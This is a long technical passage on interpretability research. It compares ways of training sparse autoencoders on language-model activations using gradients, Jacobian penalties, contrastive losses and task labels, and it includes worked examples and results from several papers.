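The three methods give different results in the two-coordinate example. The selection rule scores the large latent 3 and the small one 0.5(1 + 4β), so it keeps the small one if β is above 1.25. The angle penalty is 3 for the large latent and 0 for the small one. The matching loss is zero for every reconstruction, because the output is linear and its gradient is (0, 4) everywhere. An SAE can therefore have zero matching loss even if it reconstructs the activation as (3, 0), which removes the only coordinate that affects the output.

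### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues built the selection rule into a TopK SAE, which they call a Gradient SAE or g-SAE. Instead of the k strongest latents, a g-SAE keeps the set

K = TopK(z + β z ∘ |Dᵀg|)

where Dᵀg lists the dot product of every decoder direction with the gradient, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The absolute value gives equal priority to latents that raise the loss and latents that lower it. The chosen latents keep their ordinary strengths.

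The training loss is still only the reconstruction error, so the gradient affects the dictionary through the choice of latents. On each token, the SAE reconstructs the activation from the latents in K, and backpropagation updates only their encoder and decoder weights. Latents whose directions have little effect on the model's loss are chosen less often and so get fewer updates.

Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, but the gradients it multiplies are tiny. In samples of latents from a layer 7 g-SAE, the slope of the loss along a decoder direction averaged 0.00002 to 0.00003. Multiplying this by β gives 2 to 3, so on average the gradient makes a latent's priority about three or four times its strength. When β was too large, both reconstruction and the model's predictions got worse.

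One approach uses the gradient of the next-token loss to select the SAE's latents. This gradient depends on the word that actually comes next in the text, so the same activation can get different codes when different words follow it. That makes the approach hard to use for monitoring a model as it writes, because the next word doesn't exist yet when the latents have to be selected.

This gradient also shrinks when the model is confident and correct. If the model gives the right word probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's logit is p − 1, which is −0.5 when p is 0.5 but only −0.01 when p is 0.99. When the gradient is this small, a g-SAE with fixed β chooses latents almost entirely by strength, as an ordinary TopK SAE does, even if one weakly active latent is responsible for the model's confidence. The gradient of a logit difference, as in the basketball example, doesn't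 shrink for this reason.

Most of the experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with SAEs trained on about 14 million tokens. For the same number of active latents, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and increased the next-token loss slightly less, particularly when many latents were active. The increase in loss was also smaller than with TopK SAEs across several sizes of GPT-2. With 32 active latents, 34% of the g-SAE's latents were dead (inactive for five batches in a row), compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE.

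The steering results were stronger. Olmo and colleagues multiplied a latent's decoder direction by GPT-2's output matrix, skipping the later layers, to find the words with the highest scores. They then added the direction to the activation, ran the later layers, and measured how much the probability of those words rose. On average, the increase was more than five times as large for g-SAE latents as for TopK latents, and the probability of other words rose less.

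The strongest latents in the two SAEs were about equally strong. The g-SAE had a higher average because fewer of its latents had no effect on their words. Olmo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds more of the naturally influential directions, rather than learning artificial ones that exploit the measure.

However, the test favours latents that act directly on the next word. A latent at layer 7 might carry information to later layers that a passage is sarcastic, without directly promoting any particular words. The test would count this latent as a failure even if it controlled the tone of the whole passage. Choosing latents by their effect on next-token loss may also favour those with direct effects. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether better steering of single tokens carries over to more abstract behaviour.

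Ordinary SAE latents also influence the model more than the two-coordinate example might suggest. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 reports preliminary tests in which a four-layer model responded to SAE features significantly more than expected by chance. The tests removed or doubled one feature at a time and compared the rise in loss with the effect of other changes. Gradient selection therefore has to improve on a dictionary that already has many influential directions.

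Three human raters judged 384 latents without knowing which SAE each came from. They found g-SAE and TopK latents similarly interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so. But the g-SAE had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, although its typical latent fired less often than TopK's. Its decoder directions were also more similar to one another, and the closest pairs tended to lie where the loss was most sensitive, so some of the extra influential latents could be near-duplicates. Olmo and colleagues don't settle whether they are.

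A g-SAE needs a forward and backward pass through the rest of the model, both in training and when encoding text. In the GPT-2 experiments, it did not take significantly more compute than TopK, but that may not hold for larger models, where these passes take far more compute relative to the SAE.

Later work provides evidence that gradients identify influential latents, but not that training with gradients produces better ones. Despite its similar name, GradSAE, from *Beyond Input Activations* (2025), ranks the latents of an already trained SAE by gradient and leaves its dictionary unchanged. On Gemma 2 9B, masking the top-ranked half of the latents hurt performance much more than masking the other half, at all three layers tested. When the ranking used only activation strength, the difference was smaller in later layers.

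### Putting the gradient into the loss

A g-SAE changes which latents learn but keeps the same loss. An angle penalty would act on the decoder directions, turning active ones towards g. But g changes from token to token, and an activation contains much more than its component along g. If the penalty were strong enough to align every active direction with g, the SAE couldn't reconstruct the rest of the activation. The angle also ignores the length of g, so a token where the output barely responds to the activation would count as much as one where the activation determines the output.

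Anthropic's April update proposes a loss that uses dot products instead, which take account of both the latent's strength and the output's sensitivity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z ∘ Dᵀg‖₁ + γ|(x − x̂) · g|

Here g is the gradient of the language model's loss. The first two terms are those of an ordinary SAE. The α term sums the sizes of the latents' scores, to encourage a code in which few latents affect the output. The γ term uses the first-order rule to penalize the effect on the output that the reconstruction misses.

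The two new terms can work against each other, as in the two-coordinate example with one latent allowed, no penalty on strength, and g equal to the gradient of the output. Keeping the large latent gives a loss of 0.25 in squared error plus 2γ for the missed effect. Keeping the small latent gives 9 in squared error plus 2α, because its score is 2. The loss is therefore lower with the small latent only when γ exceeds α by more than 4.375, so a higher α makes it harder to keep the latent that determines the output.

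The γ term also reduces each token's error to one number, so parts of the error can cancel. If g were (4, 4), the term would be zero for an error of (1, −1), although either component alone would change the output by 4. The squared error is still needed to penalize such errors.

This loss doesn't require second derivatives, because the gradient at x doesn't depend on the SAE's weights. Researchers can compute the gradient once and store it alongside the activation, which doubles the storage. Anthropic tried the loss briefly on a one-layer model and found the features "about equally good" to its usual ones, but didn't regard the test as decisive. The loss was also unlikely to help much there, because a one-layer model has little computation after the SAE. Olmo and colleagues kept gradients out of their loss because they found that such terms tended to be unstable and require a lot of computation.

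*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal one. The paper reports better reconstruction, almost no dead latents and more agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds. But the constraint uses only the SAE's own weights, so despite the method's name, it doesn't align latents with the model's behaviour. In the two-coordinate example, both latents can satisfy the constraint even though only one affects the output.

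### Matching the gradient at the reconstruction

A reconstruction x̂ can produce nearly the same output as the original activation x but respond differently to the same change. For example, if x̂ sits just past a threshold that x has not reached, adding the same steering vector to each could have very different effects. Gradient matching addresses this by penalising the difference between ∇f(x̂) and ∇f(x). This difference is zero for every reconstruction when f is linear, so gradient matching would have to accompany a loss on the output or the activation.

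This comparison needs second derivatives because training has to work out how the gradient at x̂ changes as x̂ moves. The derivative of the matching loss with respect to x̂ is

2H(∇f(x̂) − ∇f(x))

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x̂. Software can compute this product without building H, but has to backpropagate through a backward pass, which takes more time and memory. An end-to-end loss backpropagates through the later layers only once.

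*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a related comparison to test transcoders that predict the output of an MLP, the part of each layer that transforms each token's activation separately. The test measures how closely the transcoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, aligns with the MLP's. For six published Gemma 3 transcoders, the alignment in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than for a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons.

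Nearly all of the transcoders' alignment came from latents that resemble single neurons. The others had an alignment of only about 0.1, except in the last few layers. The neurons themselves were already close to the best possible alignment. A transcoder trained to predict an MLP's output therefore doesn't fully capture how that output responds to small changes in the input, and a gradient-matching loss might help. The paper doesn't test one, and its results concern the derivatives of a single MLP rather than those of the model's final output.

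### Jacobian SAEs

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) do put derivatives into the loss, but for a different purpose. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. They want each output latent to depend on only a few input latents, so that a researcher can follow how the MLP computes its output from its input.

The derivatives come from a function that connects the two codes:

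1. The first SAE's decoder turns its code into an MLP input.
2. The MLP processes this input as usual.
3. The second SAE's encoder turns the result into a code.

The Jacobian J of this function has an entry Jᵢⱼ for how fast output latent i changes with input latent j. The loss adds up the sizes of these entries:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

where x and y are the MLP's input and output, and k is the number of active latents in each code.

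As a small example of how this penalty changes the dictionary, suppose two output latents equal a + b and a − b, where a and b are the coordinates of the input. If the input dictionary has one latent for a and one for b, all four derivatives have size 1, so their sizes sum to 4. If its directions are instead (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, each output latent depends on just one input latent. Two derivatives are then √2 and the other two are zero, so the sum is about 2.83. Both dictionaries can reconstruct any input perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty because its connections are simpler.

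With about 32,000 latents in each SAE and 1,000 tokens in a batch, a full Jacobian would have around a trillion entries, too many to handle. But only k latents are active on each side, so Farnik and colleagues need to compute only k² entries per token, or 1,024 when k is 32. They also derived a formula that computes these with three matrix multiplications. The penalty still involves second derivatives, because training has to differentiate the Jacobian, but only through one MLP. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs with the penalty took 72 minutes, about 9% longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

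The main results come from Pythia-410M. The Jacobian had far fewer large entries than with ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction and next-token loss were only slightly worse at a moderate λ. Automated interpretability scores were about the same. When λ was too high, nearly all the damage was to the SAE on the MLP's output, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Farnik and colleagues also trained the SAEs on a copy of the model with randomly reset weights. The Jacobian was much less sparse for this copy, and the penalty did less to make it sparse. This suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned in training, since the penalty would otherwise have worked equally well on both models.

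Derivatives describe only small changes, so the team also reduced input latents by 1, a large change given their median strength of 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly as much as the derivative predicted. But reducing a latent by 1 is a smaller change than removing it, and the penalty made the relationship between the two codes more linear. An SAE trained this way may therefore make the MLP look simpler than another dictionary would.

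Jacobian SAEs don't favour latents that matter for the model's final output. A latent with no effect on behaviour can have very few connections, in which case the penalty doesn't push training to drop it. The method also covers one MLP at a time, and the first version works only with the older type of MLP used in GPT-2. Weak connections remain, so researchers have to pick a threshold below which to ignore them. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* avoids this with a design in which two latents are either connected or not.

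### Where the first-order rule fails

Suppose the output is max(0, a − 1), where a is one coordinate of the activation, and a is 0.5. The output stays at zero for small changes in a, so the gradient is zero and the first-order rule gives this coordinate a score of zero. But raising a by 1, to 1.5, raises the output to 0.5, and the score does not reflect this effect.

The rule can also overestimate. At a = 1.5 the gradient is 1, so the predicted drop from removing a is 1.5, but the output can fall only from 0.5 to 0.

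This may be a problem for Gradient SAEs in practice. Olmo and colleagues cite evidence that language models are robust to small changes around their usual activations, which would create flat regions where the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. They suggest also using higher derivatives, but see no efficient way to do it. Higher derivatives wouldn't help in the example above, because they are all zero at a = 0.5 too.

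A better remedy is to average the gradient along the path from the original activation x to the changed one x′:

f(x′) − f(x) = (x′ − x) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + t(x′ − x)) dt

This equation is exact. As a goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is 1, gives the correct answer of 0.5. In practice, researchers compute the gradient at several points and take the mean, which is called integrated gradients. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this technique to find which latents of finished SAEs influence a behaviour.

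Averaging also helps when two latents are redundant. Suppose their activations a and b are both 1 and the output is min(1, a + b). Removing either latent leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero, so the latents look useless even though removing both reduces the output to 0. Averaging the gradients along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each latent a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to 1, the full effect of the pair.

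Each point in the average needs its own backward pass, so averaging over ten would take ten passes per batch, where a Gradient SAE uses one. Some corrections for scoring the parts of a trained model need less computation. Anthropic's March update describes one, AtP*, which fixes two causes of error in the one-gradient estimate while staying nearly as fast. The AtP* paper compares its estimates on Pythia-12B with the effects of actually changing each part.

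No average is right for every purpose, because the result depends on where the path ends. Starting from a = 0.5, the path down to 0 gives a score of zero, which is correct for ablation because removing a doesn't change the output. The path up to 1.5 gives 0.5, which is correct for steering. An SAE that selects latents by the effect of removing them would leave out this latent, even though a researcher could use it to change the output.

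## What does a contrastive loss add?

A contrastive loss requires only groups of examples whose codes it can pull together or push apart. Because it doesn't use the model's output or gradients, training can run on stored activations, as it does for an ordinary SAE. The grouping is the only source of information about the task, so a badly chosen grouping can train the SAE to encode the wrong distinction.

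### InfoNCE on sparse codes

The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE. It takes one example, called the anchor, and compares its code zᵢ with the codes of other examples. Positives are examples whose codes should resemble the anchor's, and negatives are examples whose codes should not. The similarity of two codes is their cosine:

s(i, j) = zᵢ · zⱼ / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖)

The loss for the anchor is

ℓ(i) = −log( A₊ / (A₊ + A₋) )

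where A₊ is the sum of exp(s(i, j)/τ) over the positives and A₋ is the same sum over the negatives. The constant τ is the temperature. Training averages this loss over many anchors and adds it, with a weight, to the reconstruction and sparsity terms.

Take a temperature of 0.5, one positive with a cosine of 0.8 and one negative:

| Negative's cosine | A₊ | A₋ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | 1 | 0.18 |
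| 0.6 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.51 |

The loss is almost three times as high when the negative resembles the anchor, although the positive hasn't moved.

A lower temperature concentrates the loss more on the negatives most similar to the anchor. The force pushing a negative away from the anchor is proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is their cosine similarity and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a negative with a cosine of 0.6 is pushed 1.8 times as hard as one with a cosine of 0. The ratio rises to 3.3 at a temperature of 0.5 and to about 400 at 0.1.

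Like the sparsity penalty, the cosine changes if a latent gets weaker and its decoder direction gets longer to compensate. For example, the codes (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Halving the first latent gives (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), which have a cosine of 0.45. The SAE could lower its loss this way without learning anything. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) prevents this by multiplying each latent's strength by the length of its decoder direction before computing the cosine.

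### Why the cosine stays between 0 and 1

The latents of an ordinary SAE are never negative, so every term in the dot product of two codes is zero or more. The cosine of two codes therefore can't fall below 0, whereas vectors in most neural networks can have a cosine as low as −1. The cosine equals 0 only when no latent is active in both codes.

Because the codes have no negative values, two codes can be fully dissimilar only if they use different latents. This helps interpretability, since a researcher can ablate one group's latents without changing the other's. If negative values were allowed, the two groups could lie at opposite ends of the same direction.

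The limit also raises the lowest loss that training can reach. With one positive, one negative and a temperature of 0.5, the minimum is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13, whereas it would be 0.02 if cosines could reach −1. For p positives and n negatives, Zehavi and colleagues prove that the minimum is log(1 + (n/p)e^(−1/τ)). The loss reaches this minimum only if the positives have the same code as the anchor, up to scale, and the negatives share no active latent with the anchor.

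Sparse codes also tend to be dissimilar before any contrastive training. If 20 of 16,000 latents were active at random on each token, only about one pair of tokens in 40 would share an active latent. Real codes overlap more, because some latents are active far more often than others. Even so, randomly chosen negatives may add little to the SAE's training.

### The choice of pairs

Suppose an SAE has one latent for English prose, one for author A and one for author B. A sentence about A has the code (3, 1, 0) and a sentence about B has the code (3, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.9. If the sentence about A is the anchor, the positive is identical to it and the sentence about B is the negative, the loss at a temperature of 0.5 is 0.60. If the negative were instead a line of computer code that activates none of these latents, the loss would already be at its minimum of 0.13, and training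 would get no signal to distinguish A from B.

The harder negative gives that signal, but it also pushes the SAE to drop the prose latent. Most of the similarity between the two sentences comes from that latent, so removing it from both codes would reduce their cosine to 0, but the SAE still needs it to reconstruct the activations. Training also suppresses anything that differs between two positives, because it makes their codes less alike. The SAE is left with whatever stays constant among the positives and changes in the negatives, whether or not that is the feature the researcher intended.

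### A case where contrast made things worse

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used an SAE to find which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads take part in a task. An attention head moves information between tokens, and the heads that carry out a task together form its circuit. O'Neill and Bui's tasks included indirect object identification, the two-name task that Deshpande also used, whose circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand. In a positive example, Elon and Sam finish a meeting, Elon gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Sam". The negative example replaces the second "Elon" with "Andrej", so neither of the first two names is the obvious answer.

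Their basic method has no contrastive loss:

1. Train an SAE to reconstruct the output of every head, averaged over the tokens of each prompt, on only 10 prompts.
2. For each head and prompt, record which latent is strongest.
3. For each head, count the latents that come up on positive prompts but never on negative ones.
4. Predict that the heads with the highest counts belong to the circuit.

They scored the predictions by ROC AUC, the probability that a random head in the circuit ranks above a random head outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5, and their method scored about 0.85 on this task.

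They then added a contrastive term, hoping that information about the task would help the SAE to tell the two kinds of prompt apart:

L_contr = C(P, N) + max(0, ε − ½C(P, P) − ½C(N, N))

C is the average cosine similarity between codes of the same head in two sets of prompts, where P is the positive set and N the negative set. The first part of the loss penalises similarity between positives and negatives. The second penalises dissimilarity within each set, until the average similarity reaches ε. The loss has the same aim as InfoNCE, but it has no temperature and compares averages. In ten runs with varying weights on the term, O'Neill and Bui found that the contrastive loss lowered the AUC.

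The result appears in an appendix on what didn't work, without an explanation, but the scoring rule may explain it. The loss covers all 144 heads, including those that do the same thing on both kinds of prompt. The basic method relies on such heads using the same latents for positives and negatives. Suppose a circuit head has five latents that appear only on positive prompts, while a head outside the circuit has none. If the contrastive loss succeeded completely, each head would use one latent for all positives and another for all negatives. Both heads would then have a count of one, so the count would no longer distinguish them. With ten prompts, an SAE can also easily separate the groups by a chance difference in the sample.

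On this reading, the experiment is evidence against forcing a contrast on every part of the model when the aim is to find which parts differ. O'Neill and Bui didn't test whether contrastive training yields latents that control behaviour, so their experiment provides little evidence about that.

They also tested different negatives with the basic method, on prompts in which a war starts in one year and the model has to complete a later one. The best negatives gave the end date an earlier century, as in "from the year 1523 to the year 14", so that no completion made sense. Negatives with a start year ending in 01 did worse, probably because the model could still predict a later year. Unrelated sentences lowered the score considerably. On the task with names, adding random text from a large general corpus to the training set also lowered the score. Even without a contrastive loss, negatives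 that closely resembled the positives worked best.

### Pairing adjacent tokens

A contrastive loss can be used without labelled examples. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) pairs each token with the one before it. The topic of a passage usually stays the same from one word to the next, while the part of speech changes, so a loss that rewards similar codes on neighbouring tokens should favour meaning over grammar.

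They apply this only to part of the code. The first 20% of the latents are "high-level" and the remaining 80% are "low-level". The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_contr

where x̂_high is the reconstruction from the high-level latents alone and x̂ uses all of them. The low-level latents have no contrastive term and learn to represent whatever the others leave out, so the SAE can keep fast-changing features.

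Each batch contains shuffled pairs of neighbouring tokens from many texts. For a given token, the positive is the token before it, and the negatives are the earlier tokens of all the other pairs. A second term reverses this, using the earlier token as the anchor. Both terms are InfoNCE losses without a temperature, which is equivalent to τ = 1. With non-negative codes, even a perfect arrangement lowers the loss only slightly. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, each term is 6.91 when every cosine is equal and 5.91 when the cosine is 1 for each positive and 0 for each negative. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a nearly linear loss might suit sparse codes better, but leave it for future work.

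They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. To see what the codes contained, they fitted probes for three properties of each token in a set of exam questions: the subject of the question, which question the token came from, and its part of speech. The temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on the first two, with little or no loss on the third. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and on Gemma the temporal and Matryoshka SAEs both explained 75% of the variance.

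They then changed one part of the design at a time on Pythia. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, for probes that use five latents.

| Change | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a random token fewer than 25 places back | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Make half of the latents high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Penalise the distance between neighbours, with no negatives | −7 | −10 | +1 |

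The last row shows why negatives matter. Without them, training still encourages similar codes for neighbouring tokens, but not distinct codes for different texts. In the first row, pairing tokens with ones further back made the individual question much easier to identify from the code, its subject slightly harder and grammar much harder.

An SAE can lower the contrastive loss by representing a document's language, formatting or style, because these also change slowly, so a slowly changing latent isn't necessarily meaningful. The loss also treats two passages about biology as negatives if they are in the same batch, which discourages a shared latent for biology. For a behaviour that depends on one word, such as picking the right name, there is no reason to expect a slowly changing latent to be more useful.

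The temporal latents did steer Gemma well. Bhalla and colleagues tried 30 concepts and had another language model grade whether the output contained the concept and whether it was coherent. The temporal SAE gave a better trade-off between the two than two Matryoshka SAEs. With a latent for medical case reports turned up very high, Gemma wrote a readable description of a patient when steered with the temporal SAE, but a string of repeated digits when steered with a Matryoshka SAE. One likely reason is that steering adds the same direction at every token, which resembles the normal activity of a latent that stays on throughout a passage.

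The comparison is imperfect because the judge graded each SAE's success against descriptions of its own latents, and one of the two Matryoshka SAEs had narrower descriptions, which are harder to satisfy. The result is still encouraging, because the training loss doesn't involve steering or the model's output.

### Pairing text about something the model should forget

Zehavi and colleagues propose SCALPEL, a method for unlearning, which means making a model lose certain information while it keeps the rest. They use TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, so that a model can know about these people only from training on the benchmark. The model should forget some of the authors and retain what it knows about the others.

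The target is a small part of the activation. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the three largest directions of variation in the background data had 329 times the variance of the three largest directions left in the forget data after the background directions were removed. This ratio overstates the SAE's problem, because Zehavi and colleagues rescale every coordinate to a variance of 1 before training, and the total variance in their comparison, in the millions, is far too large for rescaled data. But ordinary SAEs struggled even with the rescaling.

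For each author to be forgotten, a language model rewrites the text in 16 formats, such as biographies, encyclopedia passages and questions, and translation software sends the results through French, Spanish or German and back. Names, dates and titles stay the same. The SAE then trains on single tokens:

- **Positives** are any two tokens about the same author, whether from one passage or from different rewrites.
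- **Negatives** are tokens about retained authors or from Wikipedia. Two authors who are both to be forgotten don't serve as negatives for each other, so they can share latents.

A word such as "was" appears in text about every author. The loss requires the code for "was" in one author's biography to be more similar to the code for a name in that biography than to the code for "was" in another author's biography. This favours latents that are active throughout the text about an author, much as in the temporal SAE.

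One version of the SAE applies the contrastive loss to its whole code. The full version splits the code between two encoders, one for shared structure and one for the target:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + β₁L_common + β₂L_target

The split addresses the earlier problem with the prose latent. The common part can represent prose, while the target part is contrasted with the background.

The loss doesn't determine in advance which latents will stand for which author, so a selection step follows. For latent q and author a, the score is

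score = μ_q(a) / (μ_q + ε)

where μ is the latent's average strength, multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. The method keeps every latent that scores above a threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does. It then subtracts the contributions of the selected latents from the activation whenever they are active, and leaves the rest of the activation untouched. This avoids adding reconstruction error, which in their tests harmed the model before they had removed any latent.

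The table compares three versions on Qwen. "Separation" is the average cosine between codes for the same author minus the average cosine with background codes, and is ideally 1. "Selectivity" is the average score of the top five latents. "Margin" is the model's average probability of correct answers on questions it should still answer, minus that on questions it should have forgotten.

| SAE | Separation | Selectivity | Best margin in tuning |
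|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.01 | 1.9 | 0.073 |
| Contrastive, one code | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.528 |
| Contrastive, split code | 0.43 | 24.5 | 0.526 |

The contrastive loss greatly increases the margin, bringing the SAE level with RMU (0.531), a standard method that changes the model's weights to scramble its activations on the target. Results on Llama were similar. On Gemma, the ordinary SAE did better, at 0.313, but still scored below the contrastive versions, which reached about 0.52.

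Splitting the code increased selectivity sixfold but did not change the margin. The margins come from tuning, where each method was scored at its best setting, so they could hide differences at other strengths. In the final tests, which traced the whole trade-off between forgetting and general ability, both kinds of contrastive SAE beat the ordinary one, and SCALPEL was competitive with RMU. But the tuning figures suggest that selectivity alone is not a reliable measure of success.

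Zehavi and colleagues also tested the top five latents for each of ten authors one at a time, varying how much of each they subtracted. On average, subtracting latents with higher scores caused more forgetting for the same damage to other knowledge, although the ranking was unreliable for individual latents. This test is better evidence than the cosines because it measures how changing the model's activations affects its answers.

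### What the geometry leaves open

Zehavi and colleagues give two proofs in support of SCALPEL and acknowledge the limits of both. The first shows that the contrastive loss favours codes with no overlap between target and background, assuming that such codes exist and can reconstruct the activations about as well as any others. It identifies the codes with the lowest loss but doesn't show that training finds them. The best measured separation is 0.43, less than halfway to the ideal.

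The second proof gives an upper limit on the average disturbance to background activations. If every selected latent scores above a threshold, subtracting them changes the background by at most the strength of the intervention times their total strength on the target, divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 12.7, the value that tuning picked for one of the Qwen SAEs, the limit is about 8% of that product. The limit doesn't apply at that threshold when the method falls back on a lower-scoring latent. Because it covers only the average size of the change, a single background token could still change a lot, and a small change could have a large effect downstream.

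Neither proof accounts for the decoder directions. Suppose target activations are (3, 0.5) and background activations are (3, 0), so only the second coordinate is specific to the target. An SAE could have one latent that is active only on the target, with a decoder direction along (3, 0.5), and another that is active only on the background, with a decoder direction along (3, 0). Both reconstructions are perfect, and the two codes are perfectly separated, with a cosine of 0. But the target latent's decoder direction still points mostly along the background direction, so subtracting that latent's contribution from a target activation leaves (0, 0), which removes the shared coordinate along with the specific one.

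SCALPEL also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It filters the activations while the model runs, so the information returns if someone removes the filter.

### Learning from changes in behaviour

The pairs can also come from the model's behaviour. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues sort inputs into classes by the model's response, then look for the concepts that would have to change to move an input from one class to another. They use a bottleneck layer with only two or three outputs instead of an SAE with thousands of latents.

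The paper's example is a model that predicts from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for people in highly paid occupations and no for those in poorly paid ones. For occupations in between, its prediction depends on the person's gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, governed by two concepts, occupation and gender.

The method rests on a sparsity assumption. For each concept, there must be some pair of classes where changing that concept alone can turn an example of one class into the other, and where changing any other single concept can't. Gender does this for men and women in middling occupations. Training has two parts. A simple classifier has to predict the class from the bottleneck's output ẑ, and a contrastive constraint compares examples from classes k and l:

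minimise ‖ẑ_l − ẑ_k − δ_kl‖²

Here δ_kl is a learned shift with only one nonzero entry. The method draws several examples from each class and uses the pair that fits best, because most pairs also differ in other ways. Together, the shifts must cover every output of the bottleneck.

The constraint keeps the bottleneck from spreading gender across several outputs, which prediction alone would allow. Suppose the outputs for a man and a woman in the same occupation differ by (1, 0), with gender on the first output. A shift of 1 along that output accounts for the difference exactly. If the bottleneck rotates its outputs by 45 degrees, the difference becomes (0.71, 0.71). The classifier can undo the rotation and predict just as well, but the best shift along one output now leaves a squared error of 0.5.

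Goyal and colleagues tested this on real biographies with simulated behaviour, which they generated from gender and occupation so that the assumption held. Their method scored 0.86 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how cleanly each output represented one concept. A bottleneck trained on reconstruction and prediction without the constraint scored 0.05. In published SAEs for the same model, the two latents that best predicted the behaviour scored 0.49 at the best layer, and choosing latents with the true gender and occupation labels raised this to 0.76. The comparison is uneven, because the SAEs had not been trained on these classes and also had to represent everything else in the activation.

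In the definition, "causal" refers to changes in an assumed model of the behaviour, whose inputs are known concepts. The experiments don't test whether changing Llama's activations changes its answers, and Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work. They also applied the method to Llama's refusals, with prompts sorted by how likely the model was to refuse. The two outputs seemed to represent harmfulness and topic, but nobody can check whether the sparsity assumption holds there, because the true concepts are unknown.

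### Any difference will do

A contrastive loss can favour latents that track a prompt's topic instead of the model's behaviour. If the prompts that a model refuses are mostly about weapons and the ones it answers are mostly about cooking, a latent for weapons separates the groups well. Training can then reduce the loss without finding a latent that represents the decision to refuse. Differences in wording, length or format can cause the same problem.

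Bhalla and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their latents on two groups of responses from a dataset that Anthropic built to train safer models. Human raters had chosen one response in each pair and rejected the other. Latents for crime and violence were stronger on the rejected responses, as one would expect, but so were latents for legal language and transition words. The rejected responses averaged 49 tokens, against 38 for the chosen ones, and the legal and transition-word latents tracked this difference in length. The comparison came after training, but an autoencoder trained with a contrastive loss on the same two groups could have learned length just as easily.

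An SAE also doesn't necessarily pick up the most relevant difference when several are available. O'Neill and Bui trained an ordinary SAE on their prompts about wars. Its codes separated the centuries almost perfectly, but the years within a century, which matter more for the answer, were much less orderly.

Matched pairs reduce the problem by making the two groups alike in everything except the property of interest. The prompts with Elon and Andrej differ in only one word, so a latent for their shared length, topic or sentence structure can't separate them. Matched negatives also start out very similar to the anchor, and InfoNCE gives such negatives the largest gradients. SCALPEL gets some of the same benefit from groups rather than pairs. Its retained and forgotten authors come from the same process and are split at random, so style and format should be similar in both groups. The rewrites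 vary the wording among the positives, which discourages latents for particular phrases.

Changing one word can still change several properties of a text. Replacing "Elon" with "Andrej" introduces a new name, raises the number of people from two to three, and removes the repetition of a name. Using each name equally often on both sides of the pairs would rule out a latent for "Andrej", but it wouldn't distinguish a latent that counts people from one that detects repetition, because the number of people and the repetition change together in every pair. Separating them takes a second set of pairs in which only one of them changes.

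Even a perfectly matched pair shows only that the model represents a difference. GPT-2 could represent how many people a sentence mentions without using that number to predict the next word, and a latent for the number would still separate the prompts. To tell whether the model uses the latent, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes, as Zehavi and colleagues did when they subtracted latents one at a time.

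## How can task labels be tied to chosen latents?

After contrastive training, researchers still have to find the right latents, as Zehavi and colleagues do with their selection score. If they have labels, they can instead choose a latent in advance and train it to respond to one named concept. This training also changes the dictionary, unlike fitting a probe to a finished SAE.

### How a label's error reaches the dictionary

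The idea is older than SAEs for language models. In *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (2010), Mairal, Bach and Ponce learned dictionaries for prediction tasks. *Multimodal Task-Driven Dictionary Learning for Image Classification* (2015) describes the approach as optimising the dictionary and a classifier jointly, and reports that this works better than learning the dictionary without labels.

Classical sparse coding has no encoder. It finds the code for each input by solving

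z = argmin ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z ≥ 0

If A is the set of latents that are active in the solution, their strengths are

z_A = (D_AᵀD_A)⁻¹(D_Aᵀx − λ1)

where D_A holds the active directions and 1 is a list of ones. As long as a small change in the dictionary doesn't switch any latent on or off, this formula gives the derivative of each strength with respect to each active direction. Training combines it with the derivative of the label's error with respect to the strengths, then moves the directions to reduce the error. Inactive latents get no update.

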